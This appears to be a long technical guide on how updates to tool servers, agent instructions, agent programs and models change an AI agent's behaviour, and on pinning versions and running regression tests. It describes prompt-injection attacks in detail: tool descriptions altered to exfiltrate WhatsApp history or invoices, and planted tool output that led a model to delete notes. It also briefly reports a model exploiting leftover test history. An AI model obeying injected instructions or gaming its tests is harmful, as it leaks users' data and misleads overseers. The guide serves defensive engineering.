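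The researchers also ran eight controls. In six, the tool stayed the same or changed compatibly, and the calls had the effect the model intended. In the other two, strict handling stopped the call before it had any effect. The controls show that the update caused the difference. The researchers built the tool to change during the wait, so the 12 out of 12 result doesn't indicate how often this happens in practice. But the server sent a change notice each time, so the result does show that a notice doesn't protect a waiting call.

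### Keeping the meaning of a call fixed

If the owner runs the tool server, the simplest remedy is to pin its version. Many tool servers are ordinary packages, and an exact version number and a lockfile are enough to pin them. If the server comes as a container image (a bundle of a program and everything it needs to run), the owner should specify the image's digest, a hash of its contents, because a label such as `1.4` or `latest` can later point to a different image. The owner should also pin the configuration, because two copies of one image with different settings can act differently. When replacing one version with another, the owner can use *sticky routing*, which keeps an agent on the server version whose description it read. In Kim and Kang's load-balancer test, this removed the mismatch.

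Stating important arguments explicitly helps whether or not the server is pinned. A call with `private: true` specified a private repository under both versions of the GitHub server. The ticket agent's program could refuse any refund call that lacks an amount, so that a new default could not set the amount. It is better to put this rule in the program than in the system prompt, which the model may not always follow.

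This only works if the server reads the argument. The older Azure releases always opened the service to the public network and had no option to close it. It also would not have helped with Git or DBHub, where the two versions treated identical arguments differently.

Another option is to discard calls awaiting approval when a description changes, and have the model write them again for a new approval. This handles the GitHub upgrade and the noon update in the refund example, as long as the new description mentions the new default. Like the hash, it fails if the description stays the same. The approval also has to come from a person. Yao and colleagues tested a tool that would delete a note only if the call included a confirmation flag. Text planted in the tool's output told the model to delete something the user hadn't mentioned. The text didn't mention the flag, but the model set it anyway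 in 127 of 169 attempts.

Kim and Kang propose a more selective method, *formation-consistent dispatch*. When the model writes a call, the agent program stores the description the model used, the arguments and the exact server version. It may also store one successor version, but only if an analysis of that version's source code finds that this particular call would stay within what its approval allows. The original version carries out the call while it is available, and the successor may take over only after the operators have fully retired the original. A last check confirms the version just before the call takes effect. Adding another successor later requires a new call and a new approval.

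The analysis has to satisfy two conditions:

$$\text{actual effects} \subseteq S \subseteq C$$

*C* is the set of effects the approval permits, and *S* is the set the analysis predicts for this call on the successor version. For a call that creates a repository with only a name, *C* allows a private repository. The analysis predicts a private repository from version 1.4's code, which fits, but a public one from version 1.3's, so the call stops. If the call sets `private: true`, both versions fit. Software can verify that *S* lies within *C*, but whether *S* covers everything the server might do depends on how well people wrote and reviewed the rules for reading its code.

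To compare the policies, Kim and Kang had six calls approved under version 1.4 of the GitHub server and then retired that version, leaving only 1.3. Three of the calls stated `private: true` and three left the argument out:

| Policy | Calls with `private: true` completed | Calls without it completed | Public repositories requested | Calls needing a new approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pinning | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
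| Refuse version 1.3 for all waiting calls | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Approve version 1.3 for all waiting calls | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 3 |

Approving a whole release is the only unsafe policy here. Exact pinning is as safe as the new method but requires three more approvals. Those counts come from two calls repeated three times each, so they illustrate how the policies differ but can't be used to predict how many approvals the method would save elsewhere.

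For a support desk, pinning is probably enough, because a manager can approve a handful of refunds again in a few minutes. Formation-consistent dispatch would be more useful for work that waits for days and passes through several approvals. However, someone has to write and review the analysis rules for each tool, and the operators need a gateway, a shared register of versions and a final check at the point where the call takes effect. The researchers' rules for four servers covered 29 of 32 official releases without release-specific changes. In the other three, all from DBHub, the relevant code had moved, so a person had to look at them.

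### Servers that another company runs

The owner of the ticket agent cannot pin the payment company's server to one release, because the company chooses which software runs at its address. A tool call contains the tool's name and arguments, but it doesn't identify the description the model read or the release that should handle the request. The protocol's version numbers cover only the format of the messages. According to Model Context Protocol, any request can go to any copy of the server under the July 2026 revision, so two calls a second apart may reach different releases during a gradual update.

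The server should identify itself in each result, and the agent program may as well log what it reports. Like a model identifier, this is only the operator's own statement. The server's address may also change. Kraishan found that 370 servers, 4.2% of those with more than one version, had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same registry name. An owner who stores the approved address with the hashes will notice such a move, and should not let a registry update replace the address automatically.

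Some companies also publish their tool server as a package. Running a pinned copy would prevent changes to the descriptions and the code that translates calls, but the payment company would still control the payment system behind that code.

An agent's owner can test a tool server for changed effects by repeating the same calls and comparing the answers. *ProbeID* (2026) did this with 16 servers for 77 days. Seven tools gave different answers than at the start, although no server's reported version changed. At least one of the seven reports current conditions, so its answers should change. The researchers excluded three other apparent changes that came from their own test setup. A changed answer is therefore a reason to investigate, and the owner should choose calls whose answers should stay the same.

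For the ticket agent, one such call could look up an old charge that nobody will alter. Another could refund one dollar in the payment company's test environment, if it has one. The owner should then read the resulting payment record, because a tool may return "refund issued" even when the amount or destination is wrong. A test environment may run a different release from the live service, so even a daily test can miss a change. A limit on the size and number of refunds, set outside the model, keeps the loss small if that happens. The contract with the payment company can also require notice before defaults change.

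### Hostile updates

The changes described so far were made in good faith, but attackers can also use updates. In what is usually called a *rug pull*, a tool behaves well until people have approved it, and then its publisher changes it to do harm.

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on WhatsApp that relied on a changed tool description. In the setup described in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025), the user's agent was connected to a legitimate server for WhatsApp messages and a malicious one with a harmless-looking tool that offered a fact of the day. The malicious server later replaced the tool's description with instructions that caused the model to send the user's message history to the attacker through the legitimate server. The user never had to call the malicious tool for anything important, because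 its description was already in the model's input. Willison noted that some agent programs showed a tool's description at first but gave no notice when it changed, and recommended that they alert users to changes.

In June 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described a similar attack on businesses. In their hypothetical example, a finance team's agent checks suppliers' bank details through an outside server. An update adds hidden instructions to that server's tool description, and the agent begins to attach a summary of unpaid invoices to each request. The analyst who asked about a supplier still gets a normal answer. No single step looks wrong, since the tool is approved, the analyst is allowed to see the invoices and the server's address is on the permitted list. Microsoft also reports that attackers used such techniques against a growing range of company agents in 2026, but it names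 no victims.

Comparing hashes would have caught both attacks before the model read the new description, provided that the reviewer read the whole text and recognized the instructions in it. It would probably have missed the attack in postmark-mcp, a copy of a genuine project that lets agents send email through Postmark. According to the security firm Koi Security, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the publisher. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* notes that these emails could include password resets and invoices. It counts 1,643 downloads before the package was removed, but this is not the number of people whose mail leaked.

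Pinning was the effective defense here, because an owner who stayed on version 1.0.15 would have kept a working tool, while one who installed updates automatically would have started leaking mail. But pinning doesn't make the publisher trustworthy. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reports that the package was a copycat of a GitHub project with the same name, so an owner who had checked the publisher before installing it might have avoided it. Limiting outgoing connections would not necessarily have helped, since the copies left through the same email service as the real messages.

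### Pinning and security fixes

Pinning also keeps out repairs. In four of Kim and Kang's cases, an owner who stayed on the old version for stability would have kept the more dangerous behavior. The old release of the Git server let a tool argument overwrite local files, and the old release of DBHub allowed writes in read-only mode. Both projects published security advisories about these faults. The GitHub and Azure servers also became safer with the newer release.

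The postmark-mcp case supports the opposite conclusion, so neither "always update" nor "never update" is a safe rule. The owner needs to decide whether to install each update, rather than let it install on arrival, and to decide quickly when there is a security reason. The owner should subscribe to the advisories for each pinned server and assign one person to read them. A release that fixes a relevant fault should go through a short set of tests the same day, and the owner should switch off the affected tool until the release passes.

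Users can wait before installing routine updates. Version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp came out on 17 September 2025, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a record in a public vulnerability database, identified it as malicious on 26 September, so a two-week delay would have avoided it. Waiting depends on someone else finding the problem first, and an attack that is harder to detect could go unnoticed for more than two weeks.

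A vendor that runs its own server can repair it for all customers at once, as the provider of a hosted model can. If the payment company finds a flaw in its refund tool, it can fix it even for customers who never read advisories.

Rollbacks need the same caution as updates. If a new DBHub release breaks the agent's reports, returning to 0.22.2 would fix them, but it would also let the agent write to the database again. Before rolling back, the owner should check the advisories for the older version and cancel any calls the model wrote from the newer description.

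## Controlling updates to instructions and to the agent program

Unlike the payment company's server, the ticket agent's instructions and program can stay at an exact version. The main difficulty is finding all the instructions, because an agent may load them from several places with different update rules.

### Where the instructions come from

Claude Code's documentation covers most of the routes by which instructions reach an agent:

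| Instructions | How an update arrives | How the owner can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt built into the agent program | With a new release of the program | Install an exact version and turn off updates |
| Project instruction files | Someone edits the file | Require review before an edit takes effect |
| Skills | Someone runs an update command or reinstalls | Install a specific commit |
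| Plugins | In the background, for some marketplaces and accounts | Turn off automatic updates and fix the commit |
| Web pages read during a task | The site's owner edits the page | Give the agent a saved copy |

A company that calls a model directly writes the whole system prompt, but one that uses a finished agent program also gets the vendor's system prompt, which the vendor can edit in any release.

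According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads project instructions at startup from files named `CLAUDE.md`. A project's copy is usually kept in version control (a system that records changes to files), but Anthropic also lists a location for each user's personal copy. An agent running under an employee's account could therefore load instructions that no one else on the team has seen.

GitHub's `gh skill install` command (GitHub, 2026) installs skills for Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and other programs. If the user names no version, the command takes the latest tagged release, or the latest commit on the main branch if there are no releases, so two colleagues who run it a week apart may get different instructions. The `--pin` option pins a skill to a tag or a commit, and the update command then skips that skill until someone unpins it. Pinning to a commit is safer because a repository's owner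 can move a tag to different content.

Plugins are the most likely to change without anyone choosing to update them. According to Anthropic, most official marketplaces update automatically by default, as do those that a user adds from a claude.ai account. Claude Code downloads the new version after a session starts and uses it in the next one. It displays a notice, but if the agent runs unattended, nobody will read it. The owner can turn off automatic updates for each marketplace.

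Claude Code can also get plugins that no one installed on the machine. If a terminal user is signed in with a claude.ai account, Claude Code fetches the plugins turned on for that account each time it starts, including those an administrator has turned on for the whole organization. The user can disable them locally unless the organization requires them.

A plugin update can change more than wording, because a plugin can include skills, tool servers, hooks (commands that run at set events) and subagents (helper agents with their own instructions), according to Anthropic's *Plugins reference*. A subagent's file can name a model and an effort level, so an update could move part of the refund work to a different model. In the reference's example, a plugin starts a tool server from an npm package with no version number, so the server could change even if the plugin were pinned to one commit.

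The owner cannot pin a web page to a version. If the refund package directs the agent to the payment company's help page, the payment company can change the agent's instructions by editing the page. Ordinary documentation can also contain directions for agents. Anthropic's *Advanced setup*, for example, opens with a request to fetch the site's index before exploring further. The owner can store a reviewed copy of a page with the package, but the agent has to read the live page for current prices or outages.

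### Fixing instructions and the program to exact versions

The owner can bring these sources under control in five steps:

1. List everything the agent loads. Claude Code triggers an event when it loads a `CLAUDE.md` or rules file, and another when a configuration file changes during a session. A script attached to these events can log each file's name and hash. Plugins need a separate check, for example with `claude plugin list`.
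2. Copy the instructions into version control, including the refund package's scripts and any saved web pages.
3. Fix each outside package to a commit or a hash.
4. Install an exact version of the agent program and turn off its updates.
5. Have a second person review every change, run the agent's tests, and deploy only from the repository.

For the third step, a marketplace's catalog can list a plugin's full commit identifier or, for a zip file, its SHA-256 hash. Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* explains that Claude Code refuses a zip file that doesn't match its hash. But users can pin the catalog itself only to a branch or tag, so its maintainer can change which commit it lists. The owner can avoid this by keeping a private catalog whose entry points to the approved commit in the outside author's repository. A private copy of the package also protects against the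 author deleting it.

A version number is a weaker check than a hash. If a plugin declares a version number, existing users get an update only when that number changes. If the author edits the files without changing it, existing users keep the old text, while new users may get the new text under the same number. Plugins from a "command" source are even harder to keep at a fixed version, because Claude Code rebuilds them once per session by running a local command, whatever version they declare.

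For the fourth step, Claude Code's installer accepts an exact version number. `DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER` stops background updates, but an employee can still run the update command by hand. `DISABLE_UPDATES` also blocks manual updates. `minimumVersion` only prevents downgrades, so it doesn't pin the version. Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026) announced that administrators can require an approved range of versions, and the program refuses to start outside it. They could set both ends of the range to the version they tested.

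Vendors set different defaults for automatic updates. Augment Code's *Automatic Updates* describes a coding agent that updates itself without asking when a person is using it, but never in automated runs. OpenClaw's *Automatic updates* lists the updater as off by default. The ticket agent's owner needs to check the vendor's rule for unattended use.

### How one sentence can change a refund

Suppose the author of the refund package replaces one sentence. The line with a minus sign is the old text:

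```
- Refund a duplicate charge only after both charges have settled.
+ Refund duplicate charges promptly so that customers don't have to wait.
```

A customer writes that she sees two charges of $40. One has settled, and the other is a temporary hold that her bank will release in a few days. With the old sentence, the agent finds that only one charge has settled and tells her that the hold will disappear. With the new one, it finds two entries for $40 and refunds the settled charge. When the bank releases the hold, the customer has the product and all her money back. A model might check the status anyway, but its instructions no longer require it.

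The author probably wanted faster service, and a reviewer who reads for style would see a friendlier sentence. To review the edit as code, the reviewer can check which condition it removed, which tool calls the agent can now make without meeting it, and which old tickets would end differently, then run those tickets with both versions. Changing one sentence at a time makes it easier to tell which edit caused a difference.

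### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Even a company that tests its instructions at length can miss the effect of a sentence. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that its work had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
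|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Fault that kept discarding earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The models' weights had not changed, the API worked as before and, unlike in 2025, the systems that serve Claude did not cause the three problems. A team that called the same models from its own agent program would not have had these problems, and tests of the model endpoint would not have found them. But the changes reached the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, so they could affect products that other companies had built with it.

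Anthropic made the first change on purpose, because at high effort Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results on most tasks and much shorter waits. Anthropic explained the new default in a dialog inside the product, so the change wasn't silent for people at a screen, but nobody would see the dialog if the agent ran unattended. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and on 7 April it reversed the decision. An owner can avoid depending on this default by setting the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EFFORT_LEVEL`, which Anthropic says overrides the program's other effort controls.

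The second change went wrong because of a programming error. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each request, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit and tool call. The provider keeps recently processed input in a cache, which makes the next request faster and cheaper, but clears it after a period without activity. A user who returns after an hour therefore has to wait while the model processes the whole conversation again. Anthropic meant to remove old reasoning once, to shorten the first request after such a break.

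After a session had been idle for an hour, the program removed old reasoning on every later turn, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the program removed even the current turn's reasoning. The agent kept working but became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The repeated removals also made the cached input useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

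Sessions that had been idle for an hour were routine for some customers, although Anthropic described them as a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted eleven open at the time and estimated that he wrote more prompts in such sessions than in new ones. The ticket agent would also produce them whenever a manager took more than an hour to approve a refund. With this fault, the agent would have resumed the ticket and gradually lost the reasons for its proposal.

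The third change was a short instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic limited it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. The company tested the instruction for several weeks, found no regressions and released it with the new model on 16 April. During the investigation, it removed lines from the prompt to measure their effects (*ablation*), using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, and a single result doesn't show that all coding work became 3% worse.

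InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports a Reddit user's claim that the brevity instructions were still in the prompt after their announced withdrawal. The user's evidence includes a workaround that improved results, but it could have helped for other reasons. Comparing the prompt text from the two releases would be a better test.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the problems

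The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked inconsistent. The lower default and the reasoning fault overlapped for twelve days in late March and early April, and from 10 to 16 April the newest release had none of the three problems. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems.

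The reasoning fault got through human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and internal use. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, which few tests include. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. When Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change, Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could read the other relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

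Some users had better evidence in their own logs. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. The audit found that Claude had shifted from researching before it edited to editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in the audit, but the symptoms match. An owner who keeps complete logs could look for a similar shift, for example in how often the ticket agent looks up a charge before refunding it.

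Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt and keep measuring the effect of individual lines. New tools make prompt changes easier to review, and new internal guidance limits a change meant for one model to that model. If a change might trade away intelligence, Anthropic will observe it for longer and release it gradually.

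These steps also make sense for any owner's instructions. However, they don't include a promise to notify users whenever the system prompt changes, which one commenter quoted by InfoQ asked for. Another commenter pointed out that people notice worse answers in a conversation, whereas an automated pipeline may be three tasks further on before anyone finds the error.

### Altered system prompts on Grok

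In each of the three Grok incidents of 2025, X users got the altered system prompt because they could not choose an earlier one.

In February 2025, an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accuse Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed a recent hire from OpenAI who had not asked anyone for confirmation. According to eWeek, Babuschkin also acknowledged that code reviewers had missed the change. Users found the instruction because xAI let them read the prompt, and the company then removed it.

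On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed Grok's prompt to require a particular response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one about business software. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement that the change was unauthorized and had bypassed its review process. xAI promised to add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and publish its system prompts on GitHub.

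The new controls didn't prevent the third incident. Late on 7 July, an update to other code that Grok depended on brought back a set of old instructions. The chatbot posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", and the update was live for 16 hours before xAI took the chatbot offline. xAI used ablations to identify the lines responsible, according to its explanation quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The lines instructed Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. xAI said these instructions led Grok to repeat the views of extremist posts in the same thread.

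The published prompts were little help in finding the cause. In *14 posts tagged "grok"*, Willison first suspected two other lines in the published copy, including one that permitted politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. xAI later named the lines it held responsible, but the one about giving offense had never appeared in the published history. xAI updated the published copy by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into service.

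Willison also quotes Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt update could fully explain the episode, because similar edits would not push other companies' models into racism. If Bicking is right, the prompt triggered the behavior, but weak safety training made it possible. xAI's ablations can't rule this out, since they only compared prompts on xAI's own system.

The ticket agent's owner can guard against all three kinds of failure by checking the prompt when the program sends it. As with tool descriptions, the program hashes the complete standing instructions, excluding the customer's ticket, and compares the result with the approved hash. If they differ, the program stops or raises an alert. Reviewing only edits to the prompt file would not have caught the July failure, because a change to other code brought back the old text.

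This check doesn't cover web pages that the model reads during a task. Later in July, xAI explained that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. Nobody had changed the prompt to produce that answer. xAI then added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity.

### Automatic updates or fixed versions

The Claude Code case is evidence for both policies. An owner who had stayed on a version from early March would probably have avoided the reasoning fault and the brevity instruction, since Anthropic fixed both through new releases of the program. But an owner who had stopped updating on 1 April would have kept the reasoning fault until someone updated the program, while users with automatic updates got the repair on 10 April.

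A short delay is a compromise, as in Claude Code's "stable" channel, which is usually about a week behind and skips releases with major regressions. A week's delay would have avoided the brevity instruction, which lasted four days, but not the reasoning fault, which lasted fifteen. The vendor can skip a bad release only after recognizing that it is bad, and Anthropic took more than a month to reverse the lower default.

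Automatic updates on a delayed channel are probably reasonable for employees who use an agent interactively. These employees get fixes without extra work and can notice when answers get worse. The ticket agent is different because it can issue many refunds before anyone reads its replies. Its owner should pin the program's version and test a newer one on a regular schedule, perhaps every two weeks, but shouldn't hold security fixes until the next scheduled test.

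If the refund package contains only text, it needs urgent updates less often than the program does. If it includes scripts, a security flaw in one may need a quick repair. Text can still become outdated, for example by referring to files that no longer exist, so the owner should compare the pinned package with the author's latest version at each scheduled update and whenever the payment company changes its refund tool.

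## Choosing what an update must not break

Pinning gives the ticket agent's owner time to test an update before it reaches customers. The owner needs a *behavioral regression test*, a set of tasks that the agent performs before and after the update. The test is meant to find *regressions*, things the agent did acceptably before and now does worse or not at all. Many differences after the update will be harmless changes in wording, so the owner has to decide in advance which ones matter.

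### Writing down the required behavior

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes starting with a *behavior contract*, a document that lists what the agent must do, what it must not do and when it must stop for lack of evidence. Each rule keeps its number permanently, so a test that refers to rule 3 still makes sense after someone replaces rule 5. The contract leaves out prompts and tool names so that engineers can change them without changing what the agent has to achieve.

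Suppose the ticket agent can also create code repositories, in which engineers reproduce the bugs that customers report. Its contract might begin like this:

1. Refund a duplicate charge only if the payment records show that both charges have settled.
2. Send a refund only to the card that paid.
3. If the payment lookup fails, refund nothing and pass the ticket to a person.
4. Make every new repository private.
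5. Return a summary of each ticket as valid JSON, with the customer number, the category and the action taken.
6. Never give one customer another customer's records.

Rule 3 covers a case that teams easily overlook, in which the agent lacks the evidence to answer. If a lookup succeeds and finds a single charge, the agent has evidence that the company charged the customer once. If it times out, the agent has no evidence either way, but a model may treat both results as "no duplicate found" and tell the customer that she is mistaken. Song wants contracts to separate the two cases and specify when the agent should withhold a conclusion, hand the decision to a person or ask the customer what she means.

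Song illustrates the method with constructed examples and reports no controlled experiment, so the paper is not evidence that teams with contracts have fewer failures. But without written rules, the owner and the finance team could disagree about whether a changed refund is a regression.

### Grouping tasks by the harm a failure would do

In a total of failed tests, a clumsy sentence counts as much as a refund sent to a stranger's account. The agent's owner therefore has to sort the tasks by how serious a failure would be before adding up any results.

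Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, separate failures whose cost people can reasonably estimate, such as a mistaken refund, from those they can only rank by severity, such as a leak of sensitive personal data. An owner can accept some mistaken refunds if automation saves more than they cost. For leaks, Abbas and colleagues set a maximum probability, and no gain elsewhere justifies exceeding it. They also count losses to customers, so a wrongly denied refund of $40 is a failure even though it costs the company nothing.

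A small suite for the ticket agent could have four groups:

| Group | Example tasks | Share that must pass | Never allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Two settled charges; one charge and one temporary hold; a failed lookup | 95% | Money sent anywhere but the card that paid |
| Repository creation | A bug report with a crash log; a request that doesn't mention privacy | 95% | A public repository |
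| Structured output | Summaries of short, long and multilingual tickets | 85% at the first attempt | None |
| Refusals | A request for another customer's invoices; an angry but legitimate complaint | 90% | Disclosure of another customer's records |

These limits are illustrative. Structured output has the lowest limit because the agent program in this example checks each summary and calls the model again if the JSON is invalid. If another program used the summaries without checking them, the limit would have to be close to 100%.

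The refusal group contains legitimate requests as well as forbidden ones, because an agent that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the same problem with web search in its chatbot. The team had to test both questions that call for a search and questions the model should answer from what it knows, and needed many rounds of changes to get the balance right.

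A general list of risks can show which groups of tasks are missing. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) uses six categories: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and deliberate misuse. The table above has no task for bias and none in which a customer hides instructions to the agent in a ticket, so the owner would probably want to add both.

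### Scoring actions and the final state

An agent can report success without completing the task. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a test, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the final state of the surrounding systems. In its example, an agent tells a customer that her flight is booked, but the airline's database may contain no reservation.

A test of rules 1 and 2 could go as follows:

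1. In the payment company's test environment, create a customer with two settled charges of $40.
2. Submit her ticket to the complete agent, with the same instructions, tools and settings as in live use.
3. Read the payment records. There should be exactly one refund, for $40, to the card that paid.
4. Read the log of tool calls. The agent should have looked up the charges before it issued the refund.
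5. Check that the reply to the customer gives the right amount and doesn't promise anything else.
6. Restore the test environment to its original state before the next run.

The last step prevents one run from affecting another. In some of its own tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier runs.

Step 4 requires a lookup before the refund but leaves the agent's other steps open. Anthropic warns against demanding an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid approaches the test's designers did not expect. Its model Opus 4.5 once "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. But a support desk might not want its agent to look for loopholes in the refund policy. The contract should name the steps that are mandatory or forbidden, and the test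 should check only those.

Tests can also be wrong. Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a set of research tasks, partly because the grading rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed such faults and gave the model a less restrictive agent program, the score rose to 95%. For each task, the owner should prepare one solution known to be correct and confirm that it passes. Someone should also read the transcripts of failed runs before blaming the update.

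Code can check an amount or a JSON format, but a person or another language model usually has to judge whether a reply is clear and polite. Anthropic recommends comparing a model's grades with those of human experts and letting it answer "Unknown" when it can't decide. Song would count an undecided grade as a failure under a safety rule. Under a quality rule, Song would leave it out of the score and report it separately. The grading model is also a dependency that its provider can update. The owner should pin its version and use that version to grade the agent both before and after the agent's update. Otherwise, a stricter grader could make the agent seem to have gotten worse.

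### Adding every past failure

Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a good start for a test set. The ticket agent's owner can find such failures in the bug tracker and in customer complaints. After each new incident, someone should replace the customer's details in the ticket, turn it into a permanent test, and confirm that the faulty version fails it.

Tasks based on other companies' incidents are also worth adding. The fault that made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning appeared only after an hour of inactivity, so one refund task should include a wait of more than an hour for a manager's approval.

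Easy tickets also belong in the suite, so an owner can't save money by testing only those that the old version had difficulty with. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signs that an update to a small open model would turn a correct answer wrong. The old model's low confidence explained only some of these cases, and less on harder kinds of task. After one update, from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the model no longer named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth and chose the howler monkey. No single signal worked best across tasks and updates, and the signals tested need access to the model's internals, which hosted models don't provide.

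A suite of past failures gives little information about failures nobody has seen yet. Chishti and colleagues wrote their test prompts by hand and acknowledge that this gives no principled guarantee of coverage. It helps to check automatically, as Song does, that every rule in the contract has at least one test situation and one automated grader. It also helps to run a fresh set of cases alongside the permanent one at each update, as Abbas and colleagues recommend. For the ticket agent, the fresh set could be a sample of last month's tickets.

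### How a better score can hide more refund errors

Suppose the suite has grown to 200 tasks and the owner compares the pinned model with its successor. The old version passes 181 tasks and the new one passes 191, so the score rises from 90.5% to 95.5%. If the owner looked only at the score, they would release the update.

Zhang (2026), in *AgentDevel*, compares each task with itself instead. A *pass-to-fail flip* is a task that the old version passed and the new one fails. A *fail-to-pass flip* is the reverse. In the example, they are distributed like this:

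| Group | Tasks | Passed before | Pass-to-fail | Fail-to-pass | Pass now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 60 | 57 | 4 | 1 | 54 |
| Repository creation | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Structured output | 80 | 68 | 1 | 12 | 79 |
| Refusals | 40 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 38 |
| Total | 200 | 181 | 5 | 15 | 191 |

Refund errors have doubled from three to six, while errors in the whole suite have fallen from 19 to 9. Nearly all the improvement comes from fewer malformed summaries, which the agent program would have caught and repaired anyway. Even the refund group's score understates the damage, because the update broke four tickets and fixed one, for a net increase of only three errors.

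A total can hide broken tasks because it depends only on the difference between the number repaired and the number broken. If an update breaks 5 tasks and repairs 15, the total rises from 181 to 191, the same as if it had broken 9 and repaired 19. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) therefore measures *churn*, the extent to which behavior changed, separately from the net change in accuracy.

To compare groups of different sizes, Zhang divides the broken tasks by those that could have broken:

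$$\text{pass-to-fail rate} = \frac{\text{tasks that passed before and fail now}}{\text{tasks that passed before}}$$

The rate is 5 out of 181, or 2.8%, for the whole suite and 4 out of 57, or 7.0%, for refunds.

Researchers measured such flips well before they applied the measure to agents. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) calls them *negative flips* and credits the measure to Yan and colleagues (2021). Echterhoff's team trained Llama 1 and its successor Llama 2 for HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding. Accuracy barely moved, from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of all answers changed from right to wrong. Zhang's formula divides by only the answers that had been correct, which would give a rate of about 14%, so published flip rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

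Echterhoff and colleagues also track questions that both versions get wrong in different ways. The difference could matter at a support desk where employees know that the agent always passes foreign-currency refunds to them. If the new version refunds the wrong amount instead, the task fails under both versions and no flip appears. The owner should therefore check how tasks failed, at least in the groups where failures can do the most harm.

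### Blocking an update that fails

A *release gate* is a rule that blocks an update until its test results meet set limits. In the example, the new model passed 54 of 60 refund tasks, or 90%. The limit is 95%, so the gate blocks the model even though its total is better. The gate should also block any update that does something on the "never allowed" list, even once.

Zhang tested what happens without such a gate. The experiment used a pipeline that repeatedly edited an agent's prompts, code and tool connections to improve its work on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites:

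| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Final score on separate test tasks | 34.2% | 35.0% |
| Pass-to-fail flips in accepted versions | 18 | 95 |
| Accepted versions with too many regressions | 0 | 4 |

An owner who saw only the final scores would have preferred no gate. On another benchmark, the gate rejected a version that repaired 42 tasks but broke 28. Zhang still accepted several versions that broke between two and five tasks. A ban on any flipped result would block nearly every update, since some tasks flip by chance even when nothing has changed. The number of runs needed to tell a real regression from chance must be calculated separately, and Bhardwaj lets a gate return "inconclusive" when there are too few.

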